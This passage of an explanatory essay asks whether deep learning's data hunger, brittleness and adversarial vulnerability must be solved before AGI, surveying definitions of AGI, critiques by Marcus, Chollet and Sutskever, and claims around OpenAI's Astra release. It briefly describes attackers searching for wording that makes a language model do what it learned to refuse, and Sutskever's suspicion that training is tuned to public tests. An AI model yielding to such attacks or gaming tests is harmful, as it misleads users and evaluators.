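# Must deep learning's data and safety problems be solved before artificial general intelligence?

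## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. It could draft a contract, follow the plot of a film and pick up a new card game, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Most recent progress toward AGI has come from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple calculations by repeatedly adjusting them to make fewer errors on data. Deep learning systems have well-known weaknesses: they need far more training data than a person does, they can fail in situations unlike those in the data, and people can fool them with inputs designed to do so. Researchers disagree about whether these weaknesses are inherent in the method or only in its current form, and whether they must be fixed before AGI can be built.

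Much of the disagreement is about words. "Fundamental", "must" and "AGI" each have several meanings in this debate, so someone can consistently agree that the problems must be solved first under one set of meanings and disagree under another.

### How a deep network learns

A neural network is a long calculation. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text. The network puts them through many layers of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds to produce an answer, such as a probability for every word that might come next in a sentence. The multipliers are called parameters, or weights, and large models have many billions of them. They start out random, so an untrained network's answers are meaningless.

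Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For next-word prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If the network gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; certainty about the right word costs nothing. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, calculus shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and the training program nudges the parameter the helpful way:

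new θ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L is the average loss on a small batch of examples, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update over an enormous number of batches. Training adjusts the network only to lower the loss on the examples supplied, using whatever regularities in them happen to work. Much of the later argument depends on this.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, in which a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a network has to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world to predict text well. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task and receives a reward, often from an automatic check of whether the sum is right or the program runs, and training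 makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model released in September 2026, credits work on both stages and on alignment, the effort to make a model do what its developers and users intend.

Developers then usually freeze the parameters, and every user gets the same network. A frozen model can still pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, which change the calculation but not the parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can also write down what it has found out and consult those notes after the original conversation has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in at once. A system capable of continual learning would go further and keep changing through experience after release, without losing what it knew before.

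### The limits themselves

Deep learning systems often need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. A toddler who has seen two or three giraffes in a picture book will usually recognize one at the zoo, while an image classifier that starts from random parameters may need hundreds or thousands of labeled photographs. The classifier has low training sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a lot of training data to reach a given level of skill. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people do after reading far less.

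Data efficiency in training differs from adaptation efficiency, which is how little new experience an already trained system needs to master a new task. A language model may learn the rules of an invented card game from one paragraph, even though it was trained on more text than a human could read in many lifetimes. People can argue about "learning efficiency" for a long time before noticing that one side means training and the other means adaptation.

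Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when inputs differ from the training data in ways that people handle easily. Suppose a program learns to recognize cows from photographs taken in pastures. Relying on grass as a clue helps lower the loss, so the program may learn to do so and then miss a cow standing on a beach. The beach picture is out of distribution, meaning that it comes from a source or situation unlike that of the training data. People also do worse in unfamiliar situations, as a driver would at the controls of a helicopter, so a fall in performance counts as brittleness only when people would handle the change easily.

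Adversarial vulnerability is a weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign, which a human driver would ignore, can make a car's vision system read a speed limit. Formally, given a classifier f and an input x with correct label y, the attacker searches for a change δ, no larger than some small bound ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. With a language model, the attacker may instead search for wording that gets the model to do something it has learned to refuse. This search distinguishes adversarial vulnerability from ordinary brittleness. A model can do very well on photographs people happen to take and still fail on the worst one an attacker can construct.

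### Fundamental to what?

The strongest claim is that every neural network has a certain limit, whatever its size, data or training. Establishing this would take something close to a mathematical proof, and a single network without the limit would refute it. The human brain is also a network of neurons, so anyone who defends the claim has to name something that the brain has and artificial networks lack.

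A more modest claim is that the problem lies in networks that stop changing after training. If so, the remedy is to let them keep learning, or to give them something that does the same job. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, so long as the whole system can learn from its users and adapt to them. He added that written notes had gone "unreasonably far". If he is right, the limits of the frozen network need not limit the whole system. But it is still unclear how much notes can hold. They can easily record that a client likes short letters, but may not capture the feel for a new profession that a person builds up over a year.

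"Fundamental" can also describe a limit of only today's training method, roughly pre-training on collected text followed by reinforcement learning. A new objective, a different mix of data or a changed architecture could then remove the limit, and the result would still be deep learning. In this sense, a researcher who says the current approach has a fundamental flaw and one who says engineering will fix it may expect the same outcome and disagree mostly about wording.

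### What "must" can mean

Someone who says that these limits must be overcome before AGI may mean that no system that still has any of them could be generally intelligent. A single generally intelligent system that still needed huge amounts of data would disprove this claim.

The practical claim is a forecast that, while the limit lasts, developers will run out of data, money or time before they build such a system, even if one could exist. For example, a method that needed a thousand times more text than humanity has written could work in principle and still be useless. The relevant evidence is therefore about costs and supplies, and it can change from year to year.

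The normative claim is that developers should not build AGI, or should not release it, while the limit lasts. Proof that a system is highly capable does not refute it. If anything, capability increases the risk, because an attacker gains more by hijacking a more capable system.

These claims are logically separate, but a norm becomes a practical obstacle when companies follow it. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, after concluding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". The delay was fairly short, and it shows only that safety problems can hold up a powerful model, not that they can hold up general AI.

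### Which AGI?

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). He used it for systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book's definition included learning to solve problems unknown when the system was made. Since then, definitions have differed in what they measure.

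In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also from DeepMind, classified AI systems by how many kinds of task they can do and, separately, how well they do them. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most such tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. At the highest level, superintelligence, a system outperforms everyone. The researchers thought "Competent" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at "Emerging".

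Two of the principles that Morris and colleagues propose largely answer the question in advance. They judge a system by its capabilities, regardless of the process behind them, so a model that needed to read vastly more than any student still counts if it performs as well as one. They also judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, and set aside legal, ethical and safety obstacles to release. A system too dangerous to release can therefore be an AGI. They do treat the ability to acquire new skills as a prerequisite for generality, because nobody can prepare a system for every use beforehand, but they set no limit on how much data it may use to learn them.

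OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also doesn't depend on how the systems learned. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities have no clear market price, and that a system able to do valuable work may never do it for legal or social reasons. The second objection is stronger against definitions based on money actually made. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, mentions one that requires $100 billion in profits. Under such a definition, an unsolved safety problem could delay AGI simply by keeping customers away.

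Another way to measure progress toward AGI is to use psychologists' tests of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten components, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and gives each a weight of 10 percent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information. Since no component can make up for another, a model without that capacity cannot score above 90 percent.

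This definition therefore requires an AGI to have some form of continual learning, but not to learn from little data. The tests measure whether a system can retain a story or a procedure, and the score does not account for how much text it read beforehand. Burnell and colleagues proposed a similar profile of ten faculties, including learning, that would rank a system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They excluded the system's propensities, such as its appetite for risk or its alignment with human values, and found that good tests of learning were still scarce.

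François Chollet broke with all of this. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that serve for other things too. The inference fails for a machine that got there another way. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its formal apparatus, the measure looks roughly like this:

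intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is harder the further the test situations are from anything the system has practiced. Two programs might play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. They would score the same on a performance test, but on Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent if both started with the same prior knowledge.

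Of these definitions, only Chollet's makes data efficiency part of what general intelligence means. Its denominator includes prior knowledge as well as experience, so a developer cannot ignore pre-training and count only the examples in the prompt. The benchmark that grew out of Chollet's paper is more lenient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the current version compares the number of actions that a system and a person need to master an unfamiliar environment. This measures adaptation efficiency and does not count pre-training.

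Setting the limits against the definitions gives the following picture. The entries are inferences from what each definition measures.

| Definition of AGI | Can a data-hungry system qualify? | Can a brittle system qualify? | Can a system that attackers can fool qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth and level (Levels of AGI) | Yes | Only if it rarely fails at things people can typically do | Yes, if it performs well on ordinary tasks |
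| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Yes | Yes, if it still beats people at most paid work | Yes, unless attacks ruin the work |
| Human cognitive profile | Yes | Not if it fails at new problems or cannot store new memories | Yes; none of the ten components covers attacks |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Data hunger lowers the score directly | Brittleness lowers the score directly | The measure does not address attacks |

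None of these definitions excludes a system just because an attacker can fool it. Unlike the normative claim, the claim that AGI is impossible until adversarial examples are solved therefore needs a further premise, such as that a mind fooled by them does not really understand what it sees.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. The economic family was inconclusive without data on how far AI had replaced labor, and the others, including Chollet's, did not support it. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual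 verdicts deserve limited weight, and newer models might change some of them. It is harder to dispute that rival definitions measure different quantities and that better evidence about the machines will not by itself make them agree.

### The claims of September 2026

That problem became public when OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios reported that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he said he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces instead. When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a remark that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*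 quotes from another outlet.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year, by TechSpot's count. Huang had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That interest doesn't make the claim false, but Huang gave no definition that anyone could check it against, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained within hours.

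The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. These include the coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, an employment test, the Levels of AGI, and ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, found that none of these is a generally accepted empirical test. The evidence was also incomplete. The Society had to rely on earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. ARC Prize, on whose benchmark Astra had scored close to the maximum in one setup,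 warned that such a score does not prove AGI.

The Society also raised the question of which system is supposed to be general, which the definitions mostly don't address. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof and that the company had then used Astra to formalize and check it. A company can show an impressive range of abilities across several models even if no single model has them all.

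How much the September claims prove therefore depends on the listener's definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, because generality was what counted and the models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Anyone who accepts this must reject the claim that any of these limits makes AGI impossible, since the 2023 models had all of them. Morris and colleagues answered that generality is not enough without reliable performance. By their standard, brittleness could still rule out AGI, but data hunger is irrelevant. Data hunger does matter by Bach's standard, as it does by Chollet's.

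The normative claim, that these problems should be solved first, does not depend on whether AGI can be built without solving them. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, according to The Next Web. If Huang was right about Astra, AGI was possible despite today's limits, and Pachocki's argument for slowing down became more urgent.

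## The view that the limits belong to deep learning itself

Gary Marcus had argued for decades against relying on neural networks alone before he dismissed Huang's announcement. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he lists ten limits of deep learning and concludes that researchers must supplement it with other techniques to reach AGI. He wants to keep deep learning as one tool among several, and compares it to a power screwdriver in a workshop that also needs hammers and wrenches.

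The first problem on Marcus's list is how much data deep learning needs. People can learn an abstraction from a single sentence. For example, anyone who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can work out at once whether they have one. The deep learning systems of 2018 could not learn from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. Marcus also complains that what they learn transfers poorly. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a system that played the Atari game Breakout well failed when they moved the paddle up a little or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In his view, the system had learned responses to particular scenes without learning what a wall or a paddle is.

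Such systems are also easy to fool. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. An image classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. The list also includes difficulty with cause and effect, the nested structure of sentences, and explaining how a network reached its answer.

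Marcus thinks many of these problems, including all three above, come from a single weakness. Networks do well on cases within the range of their training examples but badly on cases outside it. They lack explicit variables, such as the x in f(x) = x, which can stand for anything, including things nobody has seen before.

### A network that had only seen even numbers

His main evidence is an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to output the same number they were given. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks copied some new even numbers but failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. Adding more units or layers made no difference.

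The training method explains why. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was always 0 during training. Gradient descent changes each connection by an amount that depends on the signal coming into it:

change in w = −η · δ · x

Here w is the weight of the connection, x is the incoming signal, η is the step size, and δ measures how much the loss depends on the unit the connection feeds. When x is 0, the weight does not change. The connections from the last digit, which was 0 in every training input, therefore kept their random starting values however long training went on. Every correct answer also ended in 0, so the network learned to end its own answers in 0 and turned 1111 (15) into 1110 (14).

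Training on more even binary numbers would not have helped. But the network's answer was not unreasonable, because "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end with 0" fit the training examples equally well. People favor the simpler rule, and engineers can give a network the same preference by making it use the same weights for every digit, so that what it learns about copying one digit applies to all of them. Marcus acknowledges that convolution, a form of weight sharing common in image recognition, solves this kind of problem for objects that move across a picture, but he replies that it is not a general solution. That is fair, but the experiment shows a limit only of certain architectures trained on certain data.

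### Systematic thought and smooth maps

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought systematicity, and explained it by supposing that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts according to rules. A network can learn to handle both sentences or only one, so its architecture doesn't explain why people who have one ability always have the other. If a network did guarantee both, Fodor and Pylyshyn would have said it merely implemented a symbolic system.

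Almost thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks on SCAN, a small artificial language of commands such as "jump around left twice". The best network scored 99.9 percent on commands like those in its training data, but 20.8 percent on longer ones built by the same rules, according to the blog post *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*. Networks that had seen "jump" only by itself could hardly ever follow "turn right and jump". In 2023, however, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard type of network, trained on many small puzzles in which word meanings kept changing, could combine new words about as systematically as people do. The network still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in its training.

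Lake had also made a broader critique with Joshua Tenenbaum and others in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world, starting from an early grasp of how objects and other people behave, and because they reuse parts of old concepts in new ones. Their argument describes what a fast learner needs, but it doesn't rule out a neural network with these abilities.

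François Chollet explained these limits geometrically in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). A network treats each input as a point in a many-dimensional space, and each layer moves the points a little closer to where the answers are. Gradient descent requires the whole transformation to be smooth. Chollet argued that such a map is reliable only where training examples lie close together and quickly stops making sense elsewhere. To learn to land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in a few attempts. He concluded that no amount of data would let deep learning models reason, plan far ahead or turn a product description into working code.

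He was wrong about the code, and the way language models work helps to explain why. The model chooses a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a long answer takes thousands of separate steps rather than one smooth one, and each step can use results the model wrote down earlier. The need for nearby examples is harder to avoid, but what counts as nearby depends on how the network represents its inputs. A program that sorts customers by age and one that sorts stars by brightness use different words but have almost the same structure. For a network that has learned to represent that structure, the first program counts as a nearby example for the second.

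### The argument from prerequisites

These criticisms support a simple argument about AGI:

1. Any AGI must learn from little data and cope with situations unlike those it has met.
2. Deep learning can do neither.
3. AGI therefore needs something besides deep learning.

Few people would dispute that an AGI must cope with novelty, but the demand that it learn from little data is less clear. It could refer to adaptation efficiency, which a newly hired accountant shows by picking up the firm's procedures within days or weeks. A machine that could not do this would hardly be general. It could also refer to training sample efficiency, which concerns how much the accountant read before the first day at work and is not part of most definitions of AGI. Much of the evidence against deep learning concerns training, and poor efficiency in training does not show that a system cannot adapt efficiently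 afterward.

The claim that deep learning can do neither is also stronger than what Marcus wrote in 2018. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", and he says that nothing is wrong with the underlying mathematics.

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, comes closer to arguing that deep learning cannot reach artificial general intelligence. A network's input and output layers are fixed, so it cannot connect to anything it was not built for. Gradient descent cannot incorporate hard rules. It also needs a differentiable objective, meaning one whose slope the training program can calculate, and many tasks have no obvious one.

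The point about fixed layers overlooks how much a system can do with text alone. A model that only reads and writes text can still operate any program that accepts typed commands. Reinforcement learning also gets around the need for a differentiable objective, using this identity:

slope of the average reward = average of (R × slope of log p)

R is the reward for an attempt, and p is the probability the model assigned to that attempt. Training needs the slope of p, which can be computed from the network, but not the slope of R. The reward can therefore be as simple as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

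Sublime also argues that, for a fixed architecture, each round of training adds less ability to generalize, until progress stops. But he assumes this pattern instead of deriving it. Even if he is right, he doesn't show that progress would stop below human ability.

Kriuk (2026) defends a more recent version of this view in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*. He accepts that larger models have become very broad, but argues that reaching AGI also requires systems that adapt without human redesign and change their own structure to suit a problem. He thinks scale has contributed almost nothing to this ability to change structure. A huge language model remains the same kind of network even when a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, would do the job better. But a human brain doesn't turn into a decision tree either. A person can draw one on paper, just as a language model can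 write one as a program. If general intelligence requires changing one's own structure in Kriuk's sense, people may not be generally intelligent.

Other versions of the argument add requirements such as planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, and reliability. A longer list helps the argument only if at least one item is both necessary for AGI and impossible to achieve with deep learning.

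In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before GPT-5 and well before Astra. The question was about current approaches, not deep learning as such, so someone who expected a new kind of neural network to succeed could have given the same answer.

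### Joining networks to symbolic programs

Marcus's main remedy is to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. A rule such as F = ma gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried. Marcus concedes that symbolic systems have often been brittle too, so he proposes neurosymbolic hybrids, in which a network handles perception and a symbolic part handles inference. Vicarious had built an alternative to deep learning that coped with several altered versions of Breakout, though it apparently could not play as many different games as DeepMind's network.

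*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how well a purely symbolic program can do. The program has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the benchmark on which Astra did so well. It solved 13.33 percent of the public set for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, higher than either scored alone. Large language models have scored much higher on this test, so the symbolic program's appeal is mainly its low cost.

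By 2026 those models were also writing and running their own programs. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra wrote Python libraries while playing unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus as finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which represent how an environment works. He had already counted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as neurosymbolic because its leaked source code used symbolic techniques, according to PulseAugur's summary of *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*.

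Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on which claim he is defending. It is consistent with his 2018 claim that deep learning needed a supplement, since Python is a symbolic system. But no engineer wrote Astra's libraries for it or told it which variables each game required. A network trained by gradient descent found useful abstractions and expressed them as code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such networks cannot form abstractions. If the supplement is the ability to run code, then AGI does need something besides deep learning, but developers have had it for decades. People could accept this version of Marcus's argument and still expect AGI soon.

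### Which of Marcus's claims have held up

Later systems have made several of Marcus's 2018 statements outdated. He suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He said it had no mechanism for learning from verbal definitions, but a current language model can use the word "schmister" once someone explains it. He also thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad, and said we could not learn from any training set how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. Chatbots now routinely answer both kinds of question.

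Marcus's most revealing mistake was about training without human labels. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, wanted networks to learn by predicting the next frame of a video. Marcus thought they would still need large amounts of data, and he did not see the approach as progress toward open-ended inference. He was right about the data, but training on a similar task, predicting the next word, produced models that do draw open-ended inferences. His complaints that networks are opaque and easy to fool also remain valid, and engineers still cannot guarantee how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

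Marcus has kept to his main diagnosis. In August 2025 he called GPT-5's arrival underwhelming and argued that the weakness he had identified in 1998 still held back the newest models. After Astra's release, he said it looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus claims success for some of his other forecasts. He recalls warning that AI companies would fall into price wars and struggle to make a profit, and that language models were unreliable. He mentions the argument that reliability is improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the money invested. Only the forecast about reliability has much to do with deep learning's limits, since companies can fight price wars over a technology that works very well.

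### The ten tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus also complained that evidence was lacking, and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as Forrester reports. He then pointed to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. They had set out the terms in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

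| Task | Intended level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its humor and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Understanding new material |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | Ordinary adult | Understanding new material |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Reliability |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Adaptation efficiency |
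| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Reliability |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Reliability in long work |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Among the best people | Originality and quality |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Among the best people | Originality and quality |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Among the best people | Originality |
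| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Among the best people | Exact reasoning |

The bet's terms do not allow ten completely separate systems, though developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost. The bet excludes physical work such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result does not depend on advances in hardware. A panel of judges will decide the result.

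The rules don't limit training data, and no task involves an attacker, so a system could win the bet for Brundage while still needing a lot of data and being easy to fool. Marcus and Brundage treat eight successes as evidence of generality, not as a requirement for it. Few people could complete eight of the tasks, and Forrester objects that several are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. It also points out that before Marcus turned the discussion to these harder tasks, he had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

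Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Some of the hardest tasks now look much closer. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The bet's mathematics task is broader, since a system must convert all of 20 papers from different areas into computer-checkable form. The bet's discovery task allows little or no human involvement, so the judges would have to decide how much Alpöge contributed. They would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

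## The view that a new way of learning is missing

Other researchers agree with Marcus that the current recipe lacks something, but they expect neural networks to reach general intelligence through a new way of learning rather than through symbolic programs. They mostly make the practical claim described earlier, that current methods will keep improving but nobody will build AGI with them until someone has the missing idea. They disagree about what that idea is. Ilya Sutskever thinks it is a principle of generalization, while Yann LeCun thinks it is a better choice of what to predict. Richard Sutton wants learning that never stops, and Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

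### The student who practiced too much

Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. He later became OpenAI's chief scientist, and in 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

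He is puzzled that models pass very hard tests and then make mistakes no competent professional would make. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

He compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes all the techniques. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and generate variations on them. He also suspects that developers design reinforcement learning exercises with the public tests in mind, which would raise test scores faster than usefulness.

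Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. If the student had been living an ordinary life for years, pre-training might play the same role for a model. Sutskever replied that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. This reply restates the difference without explaining it, and Sutskever himself calls what the second student has the "it" factor.

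He is more specific about value functions. In reinforcement learning as he describes it, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and that one grade then adjusts all the steps. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going. A chess player who carelessly loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that the move was bad. In a standard version, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, the learning signal is the change in the estimate:

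signal = reward now + V(next state) − V(current state)

V is the reward the system expects from a given state onward. Suppose a model is working on a proof and V, its estimated chance of success, is 0.6. It tries a hopeless approach, and V falls to 0.2. The signal is −0.4, so training can discourage that approach without waiting for the proof to fail.

Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a value function in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever thinks a value function would make training more efficient, but that anything done with one could also be done without it, just more slowly, so it isn't the missing principle.

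His doubts about scale follow from the same diagnosis. Pre-training attracted companies because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model. But the data is finite, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power while teaching the model little per attempt. He expected that 100 times more scale would make a difference without transforming what models can do. He gave no calculation for this, and results from the year since count against it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not decisive, since a computer can check proofs and the first student might excel at them with enough practice. Astra's near-maximum score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against his view, even though the score depended on the setup. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new methods.

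Sutskever infers from how people learn mathematics and programming that they "might just have better machine learning, period", and that human brains are proof that a better learning principle is possible. People learn both subjects reliably, though evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He grants that evolution may have done much of our learning for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because, as he remembers from his own childhood, a five-year-old already recognizes cars well enough.

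This is a reasonable argument, but mathematics and programming may not be as new to the brain as they look. People invented both, and generations of teachers have adapted them to how people think, so a student may be reusing much older abilities for language, space and planning. Sutskever also says that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make their efficiency harder to copy.

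Ilya Sutskever says he has opinions about what the principle is but can't discuss them. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), after seeing some of its secret research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up", so he does not oppose scaling. Nvidia's investment is some evidence that the research is good, though Nvidia also sells SSI its chips. FutureSearch found in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) that SSI had released no model, product or paper by late November, and gave a 40 percent chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

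Outsiders can't yet test Sutskever's idea. A published method that reached the same skill with far less training data, and carried that skill over to quite different work, would support it. If scaled-up versions of ordinary models do this first, his principle may still exist, but AGI won't have required it. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

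LeCun has published his idea. He ran AI research at Meta for more than a decade, and *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reports that he left to start AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to French Tech Journal. LeCun promised "the third revolution in AI", which would follow deep learning and chatbots and bring AI that understands the physical world (*Le Monde*, quoted in CNIL's *From language models to world models*).

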